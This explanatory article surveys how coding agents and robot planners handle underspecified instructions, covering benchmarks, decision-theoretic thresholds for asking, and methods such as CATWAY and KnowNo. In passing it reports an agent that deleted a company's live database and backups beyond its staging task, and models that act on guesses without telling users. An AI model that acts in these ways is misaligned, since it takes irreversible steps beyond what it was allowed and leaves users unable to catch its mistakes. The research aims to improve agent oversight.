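# Underspecified instructions for coding agents and robots

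## What is an underspecified instruction, and what can an agent do with one?

An underspecified instruction leaves out information that a competent person would need to be sure of doing the task correctly. People give each other such instructions all the time, and they now also give them to household robots and coding agents (language-model programs that read and change software).

Suppose a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The instruction fits both bowls equally well, but the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) use this case in *Robots That Ask For Help* to introduce a robot planner that asks for help when it is unsure.

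The software example is a bug report for OpenRefine, a program for tidying tables of data. According to the report, importing a TSV file (tab-separated values) strips the spaces around each value even when the user has switched trimming off. The same part of the program also imports CSV files (comma-separated values), and the report left open whether CSV import should change too. The correct repair changes only TSV import. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built around requirements that real bug reports leave unstated.

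*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that an instruction can leave open: what operation to perform, which object to perform it on, and how far the operation may reach. The bowl instruction doesn't specify the object, and the bug report doesn't specify how far the operation may reach.

### Robot planners and coding agents

A planner is the part of a robot that turns an instruction into the next step, and in recent work it is usually a language model. The planner of Ren and colleagues receives, as text, the instruction, a description of what the robot observes, and a few worked examples from other scenes. It writes possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, and a separate low-level module converts the chosen step into movement. Such a planner's only information about the kitchen is the description, so if the description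 mentions two bowls but not what they are made of, the planner cannot determine that one of them is dangerous to microwave.

A coding agent runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs it and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all work this way. Users can choose to approve every action, only the riskier ones, or none at all. Ji and colleagues see a shift towards approving none, which leaves the agent's own judgment as the only check before an irreversible step.

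### Clear, ambiguous, underspecified, infeasible

A clear instruction is feasible and has one reasonable reading. An ambiguous one has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different actions. In an example from *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous because the workshop stocks three types of bolt. An infeasible instruction needs an object, a place or an ability that the robot lacks. Derner adds unsafe instructions, which break a safety rule or come from someone with no right to give them.

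Whether a request is clear, ambiguous or infeasible depends on more than its wording. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person saying "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with a coffee machine, water and bread. The request is clear for a cooking robot, which should make coffee. It is infeasible for a cleaning robot, which cannot help, and ambiguous for a massage robot, which could help but would need more information.

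Ambiguity and underspecification overlap but are different. The bowl instruction is both ambiguous and underspecified. The TSV report has a clear meaning but leaves out a requirement. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems by using several versions of the same task. One task asks for an exact count of the lines in a file. Its ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, and its incomplete version names the file but not what to produce. *AM-Bench* also makes ambiguous and incomplete versions of the background information a task needs and of the limits on what the agent may do. Across 20 pairings of model and harness, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether the change was to the request, the background information or the limits.

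Instructions can also contradict themselves. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) describe a request for statistics about schools in northern California that then names schools in the south. No interpretation satisfies both parts, so someone has to decide which one to drop.

Software and robotics researchers define underspecified instructions differently. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls an instruction underspecified when it lacks information that an expert would need to produce a successful solution. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of kitchen tasks, calls an instruction ambiguous when at least one step of the plan leaves several choices open, given what is in the room, and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences.

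The two definitions give different results for the TSV report. An expert could write a working repair without asking anyone, and would probably leave CSV import alone, so the report is arguably complete under the software definition. Under the kitchen definition it is underspecified, because there are two ways to change the whitespace setting and one of them breaks something. The kitchen definition is more sensitive, but its idea of harm is loose. One of its examples is a request for coffee in "a mug" when the kitchen has a glass mug and a ceramic one, where the wrong choice would at worst slightly annoy someone.

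Researchers also disagree about terms. Ivanova and colleagues use "underspecification" only for requests like "cook something delicious", which have many right answers and may need no conversation. They object to Park and colleagues calling such requests ambiguous. The objection seems fair, because if any good dish will do, the request is open but omits nothing a competent cook needs.

### Why people leave things out

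The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of why speakers say as little as they do. He started from the observation that conversation is usually a cooperative enterprise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* explains, he formulated a Cooperative Principle, which tells speakers to contribute what the purpose of the talk requires at that point, and he divided it into four categories of more specific maxims. The course handout *Grice’s System* lists them:

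- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

The second half of the maxim of Quantity accounts for most omissions. A person who wants leftovers heated does not describe the bowl's material or its place on the counter, because the listener can presumably see which bowl holds them. The omission relies on shared knowledge, and when the listener lacks that knowledge, the speaker breaks the maxim against ambiguity without noticing.

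The maxims also explain why some questions are foolish. Ivanova and colleagues do not want a kitchen robot to ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, because everyone knows the answer and a person who prefers them unwashed should say so. They are more forgiving of obvious questions about safety.

The same reasoning settles most of the TSV case. The reporter complained only about TSV import. If they had also wanted CSV import changed, Quantity would have required them to say so, so a cooperative reader leaves CSV alone and hardly needs to ask. The bowl case is harder than it looks. Ren and colleagues want the robot to ask which bowl. Ivanova and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot chooses a plate for heating buffalo wings. The right answer there is any microwave-safe plate, which a good robot could often work out for itself. In the bowl case, much depends on where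 the food is. If it is already in the metal bowl, the robot can't work out what the person wants done just from knowing about microwaves.

People still ask clarifying questions fairly often when they work together. Ivanova and colleagues cite a finding that clarification makes up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person carries out another's instructions.

### The possible responses

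An agent faced with a gap has five basic options.

| Response | The bowl | The TSV report |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Ask which bowl, before touching either | Ask whether CSV import should change, before editing |
| Look | Check which bowl has food in it | Read the importer and its existing tests |
| Assume | Announce the choice of the plastic bowl and go on | Repair TSV import and tell the user that CSV import stays as it was |
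| Proceed silently | Put one bowl in and start the microwave | Edit the importer and report the bug as fixed |
| Refuse | Decline, if there is no microwave | Decline, if the program has no TSV import |

Refusing is appropriate when an instruction is infeasible or unsafe, but it is a poor response when one question would supply the missing information. Ji and colleagues also count deferring as a form of not acting, distinct from asking and refusing.

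*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of when the other responses are legitimate. In their account, a request takes certain claims for granted. Someone who tells an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits. The agent may act only if, for each such claim, it has seen that the claim holds, the user has settled it in reply to a question, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while the act can still be undone. These conditions correspond closely to looking, asking and assuming. An agent that proceeds silently meets none of them unless it has already checked. Zhao and colleagues cite a precedent in American agency law, under which a human agent who should realize that an instruction may have conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

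An agent should first look for the missing information where looking can work, since reading a record or a file takes none of the user's time. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that an agent can search the codebase to find which code needs changing, but often only the user knows what behavior they expect. Looking can also fail through no fault of the agent. If a search tool returns only the first match, and the records give no other clue, the agent sees the same result whether there is one reservation or two. Zhao and colleagues prove that, until it asks a question, no agent can then act less often when there are two reservations than when there is one, however carefully it reads.

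An agent that states its assumption and one that proceeds silently can take the same action, but stating the assumption can let the person catch a mistake. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who relies on public transport and books accommodation from an agent's travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car. One sentence about the car would have prevented the booking. The person has to learn of the assumption while they can still act on it. If an agent cancels the first of two reservations, telling the person afterward is of little use unless the airline can restore the booking. Before an irreversible act, the agent would have to announce its assumption early enough for the person to object, which is nearly the same as asking.

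Agents do not reliably disclose their guesses, even when disclosure would work. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 models, none of them among the newest, a version of the task with an undo tool. Models that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve models acted after learning that a second record existed, but 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

### How SWE-bench scores a software task

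Most tests of coding agents cannot distinguish an announced guess from a silent one because of how they are scored. Many follow the design introduced in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which pairs real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from GitHub, a site where many programmers keep and discuss their code, with the changes that developers accepted to resolve them. *SWE-bench* contains 2,294 tasks, selected from about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 Python projects.

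The agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's full set of files (the repository) as it stood before the developers' repair. The average repository has about 438,000 lines of code. The agent edits the files, and the evaluators then run tests that the agent has not seen. Tests that failed before the developers' repair and passed after it check whether the agent has solved the problem. Tests that passed both before and after check whether it has broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if all these tests pass, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

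Hidden tests can check for requirements that the issue doesn't state. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue reporting that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording, which the library's developers had worked out in a discussion that the agent cannot read. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged 38.3% as underspecified. That figure is biased upward because three people checked each task and OpenAI kept the most severe verdict. OpenAI then published 500 tasks that had passed the screening.

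Scores have since risen so much that ability on fully described tasks is no longer the obvious obstacle. The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the original tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on its own screened set, partly because, as *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, models trained on the problems had learned details needed to pass the underspecified tests.

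This kind of scoring counts only the edited code, so an agent that tells the user it left CSV import alone gets the same score as one that makes the same edit and doesn't mention it. Trinh and colleagues similarly object that a lucky guess scores the same as a careful question. A few recent studies, including *AgentHabit* and *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), also examine what the agent writes to the user. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* covers agents that write research reports and sorts their responses into those that ask, those that state an assumption and continue, and those that show no sign of having noticed a gap.

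### Why acting raises the stakes

An agent's wrong guess takes effect at once, sometimes permanently, whereas a wrong answer in a chat has no effect until a person acts on it. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. The instruction did not confine the agent to that copy. It deleted the company's live database along with backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them.

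In a task with many steps, a wrong guess early on also affects later decisions. Ren and colleagues note that what a robot does at one step changes what it will observe at the next. Similarly, a coding agent that misreads a requirement in its first file goes on to write other files that fit the misreading. Trinh and colleagues observe that experienced engineers ask first when acting on the wrong interpretation would waste hours of work.

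Finally, the error can look like success. When Huang and colleagues blurred or removed the limits on agents' actions, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, while compliance with the limits fell by 73. The scoring deliberately held agents to rules that some versions of the task never mentioned, so the drop is more a measure of how often the vague or missing limits mattered than of carelessness. In one task, the agent must set access permissions on a folder without reading a forbidden credential file. An agent that reads the file fails, even though a person who checks the folder afterwards may find every permission correct.

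## When is a question worth its cost?

A question is worth asking when the answer is expected to prevent more loss than asking causes. In decision theory, this comparison uses the expected loss of each action, which is the loss in each possible case multiplied by the probability of that case, added up over all the cases.

Suppose a coding agent working on the OpenRefine bug report is 80% sure that CSV import should stay as it is. A wrong guess would take the maintainers an hour to fix, while a question would take them five minutes to answer. Guessing then has an expected loss of 20% of 60 minutes, or 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the agent is 95% sure, the expected loss falls to 3 minutes and it should go ahead. The break-even point is 1 − 5/60, or about 92%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the general version: if an agent's probabilities are accurate,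 the confidence threshold that minimizes expected loss is 1 − (loss from involving a person / loss from an error).

The value of information is how much an answer lowers the expected loss. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent estimates this value for each question it might ask. It compares how well it expects to do by acting now with how well it expects to do after hearing an answer, averaged over the possible answers according to how likely each one is. The difference is the question's value, and the agent asks only if that exceeds the question's cost. In the example, at 80% confidence, the value is 12 minutes and the cost is 5. A question has no value if none of the possible answers would change the agent's action, however much the agent would learn from them.

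Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 18 of 20 conditions, it matched or beat the best alternative. The researchers had tuned the alternatives' number of questions or confidence threshold by hand.

People follow the rule only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 118 people how likely they would be to act or to ask in various situations. In one, a friend wants a pot from "the cabinet" and the kitchen has one, two or three cabinets. Uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty raised it no further. More serious potential mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only about 4 points. Uncertainty made people much more willing to ask even when mistakes were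 minor, although opening a second cabinet takes about as long as asking.

### Earlier uses of the rule

The rule is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used the text to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

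Horvitz scored each outcome by its utility, which is the opposite of a loss. If the agent can only act or do nothing, the two choices have equal expected utility when the probability that the user wants the action is a / (a + b). Here a is how much worse an unwanted action is than leaving the user alone, and b is how much better a wanted action is than doing nothing. The utility of asking usually falls between those of acting and doing nothing. A needless question annoys the user less than an unwanted appointment, but a user who wants the appointment would rather have it straight away. This gives two thresholds, and the agent does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

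Horvitz noted that these thresholds change with the situation. The threshold for acting should be higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is more disruptive then, and it can be lower when the user is in a hurry and inaction does more harm. If LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it avoided both asking and guessing by opening the calendar at the relevant week and leaving the rest to the user.

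LookOut only had to decide whether to ask about one goal. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) studied which question to ask. Its example is a post on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system that lacks details needed to solve the problem. Asking for the Ubuntu version is useful, but asking for the make of the wifi card is unlikely to help. Asking whether the user runs one exact version on one exact type of processor is too narrow, because a "no" would rule out only that combination.

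"Learning to Ask Good Questions" ranks clarifying questions by the expected value of perfect information, a standard measure of how much it would help to learn something for certain before acting. For each possible answer to a question, the formula multiplies the answer's probability by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, then sums the results. The researchers collected about 77,000 forum posts, trained a model on about 62,000 of them, and compared its rankings with experts' choices on 500 of the posts held back for testing. At least one of two experts had called the model's top question the best in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a similar neural network without the formula and 17.5% for random choice. The advantage over other neural networks was no longer significant when the researchers removed the question that someone had actually asked. The formula has no term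 for the cost of asking, so it can rank questions but can't determine when an agent should stop asking.

### A worked example

CATWAY, the system that Derner published in November 2026, puts a price on both kinds of mistake. It is a gate, meaning software that decides before each robot action whether the robot should execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The gate starts from a table of losses:

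| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers have no unit, and only their relative sizes matter. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2 because a person who insists might get the robot to carry it out. Derner shows that this equals 1 for the question plus a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20.

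Now suppose a robot hears "Put a bolt in tray 1". The instruction is either clear, with probability p, or ambiguous, with probability 1 − p. The expected losses are:

- Execute: 0 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 5p
- Ask: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- Refuse: 4 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 + p

Refusing is always 3 worse than asking, so it can be ruled out. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear, executing is better than asking when 5 − 5p < p. The robot should therefore act without asking only when p is greater than 5/6, or about 83%.

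If the alternative to "clear" is "unsafe", the same steps give:

- Execute: 20 × (1 − p) = 20 − 20p
- Ask: p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − p
- Refuse: 4p

Executing beats asking when 20 − 20p < 2 − p, or p > 18/19, about 95%. Refusing beats asking when 4p < 2 − p, or p < 2/5. The robot therefore executes when p is above about 95%, refuses when it is below 40% and asks in between. In decision theory, this is a three-way decision, in which the losses determine whether to accept, reject, or postpone the choice and gather more information.

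When an instruction could be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, the robot executes it only if the probability of "clear" exceeds the sum of 5 times the probability of "ambiguous", 2 times that of "infeasible" and 18 times that of "unsafe". The robot may therefore need to respond differently to two instructions that are equally likely to be clear. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear, 8% ambiguous and 2% unsafe, the weighted sum is 0.76, which is below 0.9, so the robot should act. If it is 90% likely to be clear, 5% ambiguous and 5% unsafe, the sum is 1.15, which is above 0.9, so the robot should ask.

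Derner's table sets no penalty for asking about a truly ambiguous instruction. This is debatable, since the person spends time answering whether or not the instruction is ambiguous. A penalty of 1 for every question would lower the first threshold only slightly, from 5/6 to 4/5.

### Cheap repairs, costly interruptions and stated assumptions

For a choice between clear and ambiguous, the threshold in Derner's scheme is L / (L + q), where L is the loss from acting on an ambiguous instruction and q is the loss from a needless question. Changing either number moves it:

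| Situation | L | q | Execute if "clear" is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derner's values | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| The mistake is easy to undo | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The person is hard to interrupt | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| The mistake does lasting damage | 50 | 1 | 98% |

The cost of asking matters less when an instruction may be unsafe. In the clear-or-unsafe case, doubling every cost of asking lowers the threshold for acting without a question only from 95% to 89%. Increasing the loss from an unsafe action to 100 raises it to 99%. The point at which the robot refuses stays the same, so the robot asks more often but doesn't refuse more often.

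An undo button helps only if somebody notices the mistake, and the chance of noticing also affects whether an agent should state its assumption and proceed or ask first. The agent that is 80% sure about CSV import has an expected loss of 12 minutes if it proceeds silently and nobody notices a wrong guess in time, compared with 5 minutes for asking. Suppose instead that it states its assumption in a sentence that takes half a minute to read, and that the maintainer catches a wrong assumption nine times in ten and then needs ten minutes to correct it. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60), or 3.5 minutes, so stating the assumption is better than asking. If the maintainer catches only half of the wrong assumptions, the expected loss rises to 7.5 minutes and the agent should ask.

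*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares the value of asking first with the value of acting now and possibly being corrected. It uses a language model to list what the user might want and to simulate the user's replies. In one test, the agent answered ambiguous questions from a simulated user. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions, and the total number of clarifying questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose for the methods it was compared with.

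The second test used household tasks, such as preparing an omelet for a user who had not stated preferences like non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. It also did about 6 percentage points better than always asking. This test did not allow corrections, so only the first test is evidence about when to assume. Both tests used simulated users, and the household test ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a much older model than today's best. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together.

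### How CATWAY performed

To get the probability it needs for each of the four conditions, CATWAY prompts a language model ten times to choose the condition that fits the instruction, and once to score ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the ten votes and three scores into four probabilities. Derner fitted the regression on 432 labelled household instructions, some of them from AmbiK, and then kept it fixed.

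He tested the frozen gate on 441 other household instructions, on 181 instructions for an assembly robot and a delivery robot, and on 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. The answers came from three small models, Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, each run in two setups, with and without brief reasoning beforehand. The table gives the mean loss per instruction across these six setups. The direct prompt only asks the model to execute, ask or refuse, and the cost-aware prompt includes the loss table. The unguarded agent writes a plan, and the plan's first step counts as its decision. The conformal rule uses conformal prediction to decide which conditions remain plausible.

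| | Model calls | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

On household instructions, CATWAY's loss was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the three methods that use a single call. Its loss was significantly lower in all 18 household comparisons (three methods in each of six setups). It was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons for the new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV, but it was never significantly higher. The comparison favors CATWAY somewhat, because the single-call methods saw no labelled examples. The conformal rule, which was fitted to the same household data, did about as well as CATWAY outside the household setting.

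CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions with any of the models. The conformal rule also executed none, and the cost-aware prompt executed only five in 852 attempts, so this result doesn't set CATWAY apart. Its safety and lower loss came with more questions. CATWAY executed 72% of the clear household instructions, while the direct prompt executed 92%.

The whole evaluation took place in text. No robot moved, even in simulation, and a script answered the robot's questions. CATWAY-Lite, a version with only two model calls, had a household loss of 0.325, so two calls provide much of the benefit of eleven.

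### Why a unanimous vote makes a poor probability

A model that gives the same answer ten times is consistent, but it can still be wrong. Depending on the setup, the ten votes were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the household instructions used for fitting. On the household test, Gemma 4 without reasoning voted unanimously that 199 instructions were clear, but 38 of them were not clear by Derner's labels, so these votes were correct about 81% of the time. For the new robots, all 42 of its unanimous "clear" votes were correct.

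A common remedy is to add a small number of imaginary votes, v, to each of the four conditions. After ten votes for "clear", the probability of "clear" becomes (10 + v) / (10 + 4v), and the probability of each other condition becomes v / (10 + 4v). With Derner's losses, and leaving out the shared denominator, the expected loss is 5v + 3v + 20v = 28v for executing and (10 + v) + v + 2v = 10 + 4v for asking. The robot should execute only if 24v < 10, or v < 5/12 (about 0.417).

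Every unanimous "clear" vote gets the same probability, so a robot that relies on votes alone executes either all instructions with such a vote or none of them. The household data gave v = 0.447 for Gemma 4 and 0.562 for Claude Haiku 5.5, both without reasoning. Both values are above the limit, and with votes alone these two setups never executed a clear instruction in any test. On TRUST-NAV both lost 0.49 per instruction, while CATWAY lost 0.09 and 0.13 with the same models. These results were partly due to chance, because if the fit for Gemma had been one step lower on the grid of values Derner tried, its loss with the new robots would have been 0.039 instead of 0.271.

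The graded scores help because they can differ between two instructions with the same unanimous vote. With them, CATWAY executed between 89% and 100% of the instructions unanimously voted "clear" for the new robots.

### Who sets the losses?

Derner describes his losses as a preference, not an estimate, and he did not ask robot operators for theirs. To check how much the results depend on them, he changed the loss from an unsafe action to values between 5 and 100, and CATWAY's mean loss with the new robots stayed between 0.050 and 0.091. The gate can also use a new loss table without retraining, because its probabilities don't depend on the table. But we can't infer from robustness on a benchmark that a particular household would accept being asked about more than a quarter of its clear instructions. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Setting the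 thresholds is probably easier for most people than putting a number on how bad a mistake would be.

People disagree about when an agent should ask. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students labeled 156 scenarios involving files, calendars, purchases and similar tasks, choosing whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on only 79. A single loss table would therefore be wrong for many users, even if the agent's probabilities were perfect.

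Pochampally also tested whether models respond to features that should change the losses. In one pair of scenarios, the user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can either move a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Across ten models from 2026, making an action irreversible lowered the share of runs in which the model chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. These effects are in the right direction, but their size depends heavily on the model, and more than half of the scenario pairs also changed something other than the intended feature.

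### Can the agent's probabilities be trusted?

An agent that overestimates its own accuracy by 10 percentage points acts as if its threshold were 10 points lower. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured such errors in eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average and was right 78% of the time, but in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

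The models also differed in how sure they had to be before acting. GPT-5-mini switched from handing over decisions to acting on its own at about 53% accuracy, while the trend for Llama 3.3 70B never reached a switching point, even at 100%. No single threshold can suit every task, but someone who replaces one model with another may greatly change the threshold without knowing it.

Wording also affects whether a model acts. When Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act changed by up to 52.5 percentage points. All ten models were also less likely to stop and ask when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A gate calibrated on a model's judgments may therefore be a poor predictor of what the same model does without the gate.

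### Does it help to tell a model the costs?

Putting the losses in the prompt and letting the model do the arithmetic worked poorly in early tests. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with stated scores. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the same scores were presented as a gamble, with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could do the arithmetic, but mostly failed to apply it while also answering a question. Using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision helped when the stakes were high.

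*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a right answer and none for declining. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. The researchers then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this reduced the losses of all ten models, but every one still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Their stated confidence was too inflated for the correct threshold to prevent a net loss.

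Reasoning can help models decide when to hand a decision to a person if the prompt also states the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that an error costs four times as much as handing over the decision. For Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs without reasoning raised the share of correct decisions about whether to hand over only from 62% to 64%. Reasoning alone left it at 62%, but the two together raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with stated costs, and to 87% when more reasoning was added. CATWAY's results fit this pattern, since the cost-aware prompt was the best of the single-call methods, and outside the household setting it was not significantly worse than CATWAY in four of the six setups. Without stated costs, more reasoning can even lead to worse decisions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort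 increased.

Models are much better at following a rule than at working one out from prices. Three models made the right decision at least 97% of the time when Pochampally gave them a written policy that settled each case. An operator will probably do better to decide in advance when the agent should ask, and write a rule such as "ask before deleting anything permanently", than to tell the agent what a lost file is worth.

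## How can a robot planner be made to ask only when it is unsure?

Because language models are often overconfident, a robot that acts whenever its planner is 85% confident may fail far more than 15% of the time. In 2023, Ren and colleagues proposed KnowNo, a method that works around this overconfidence without correcting it. They run the model on a few hundred example scenes with known answers and record how much confidence it gives to the right action in each. They then use these records to set a threshold below which the robot can safely ignore an action. The robot carries out the remaining action if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several. Much of the later work on robots that ask for help starts from this design.

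### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

A planner could score a possible next step by the probability that the model would write the sentence describing it. That probability is a product with one factor for each token (a word or piece of a word), so longer sentences tend to score lower whatever their merit. KnowNo avoids this by reducing each option to one letter:

1. The model reads the instruction, a description of the scene and a few worked examples, and writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning.
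2. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
3. The model reads the options, now labelled A to E, and has to name the correct one. The software records the probability of each letter as the model's next token.
4. Conformal prediction removes the options with low probabilities. The options that remain form the prediction set.
5. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks the right option. If that is the fifth option, the person supplies the missing action. If the right option is not in the set, the person stops the robot and the task has failed.

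The robot can turn the set of remaining options into an ordinary question. Suppose the options are to put the peanut butter on the blue plate or the green one, and one plate is for foods the person likes and the other for foods they dislike. The robot can ask whether the person likes peanut butter.

In simulated tasks with a 15% error target, scoring each option's whole sentence instead of its letter raised the help rate from 18% to 32% in the easiest setting, and from 79% to 100% in the setting where the options varied most in length. Correcting the sentence scores for length did not improve the results.

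### How conformal prediction sets the cut-off

Conformal prediction needs a calibration set, which is a collection of scenes with known right answers. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenes for each experiment, and labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. Each scene gets a nonconformity score:

s = 1 − (the model's probability for the right option)

A score near 0 means that the model strongly favored the right option. The user then chooses a tolerated error rate, ε. With N calibration scenes, the cut-off q is the k-th smallest score, where

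k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

For 400 scenes and an error target of 15%, this is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so q is the 341st smallest score. In a new scene, the prediction set contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. The method then guarantees that

P(the right option is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof compares the new scene's score with the 400 calibration scores. If the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. The right option is left out of the set only if its score is higher than the 341st smallest calibration score, and the chance of that is at most 60 in 401, or just under 15%. This bound holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If a poor model often gives the right option a low probability, q rises, the minimum probability falls, and more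 options stay in the set.

In the two-bowl example, with invented numbers, suppose calibration gives q = 0.80, so an option needs a probability of at least 20%. For "place the bowl in the microwave", the model gives 62% to the plastic bowl, 25% to the metal bowl and 13% to the other three options together. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks. If the metal bowl had only 12%, the robot would heat the plastic one without asking. A user who wants fewer errors could set ε to 5%, which makes q the 381st smallest score. If that score is 0.90, an option needs only 10%, so the metal bowl would stay in the set at 12% and the robot would ask.

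The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a robot has only one, which may give lower coverage (the share of new scenes whose prediction set contains the right option). With 400 scenes and the 341st smallest score, about one calibration set in a hundred gives coverage below about 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, called dataset-conditional, which lowers the error rate used in calibration until 99% of possible calibration sets would reach the target. This error rate can be calculated because coverage follows a known beta distribution across calibration sets. For 400 scenes and an 85% target, it is about 11%, which means using the 357th smallest score.

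### Tasks with several steps

A robot that sorts three objects makes at least three decisions. If each had an independent 15% chance of leaving out the right option, the robot would include the right option in all three only 61% of the time. The proof also fails, because it requires independent scenes, and what a robot sees at its second step depends on what it did at its first.

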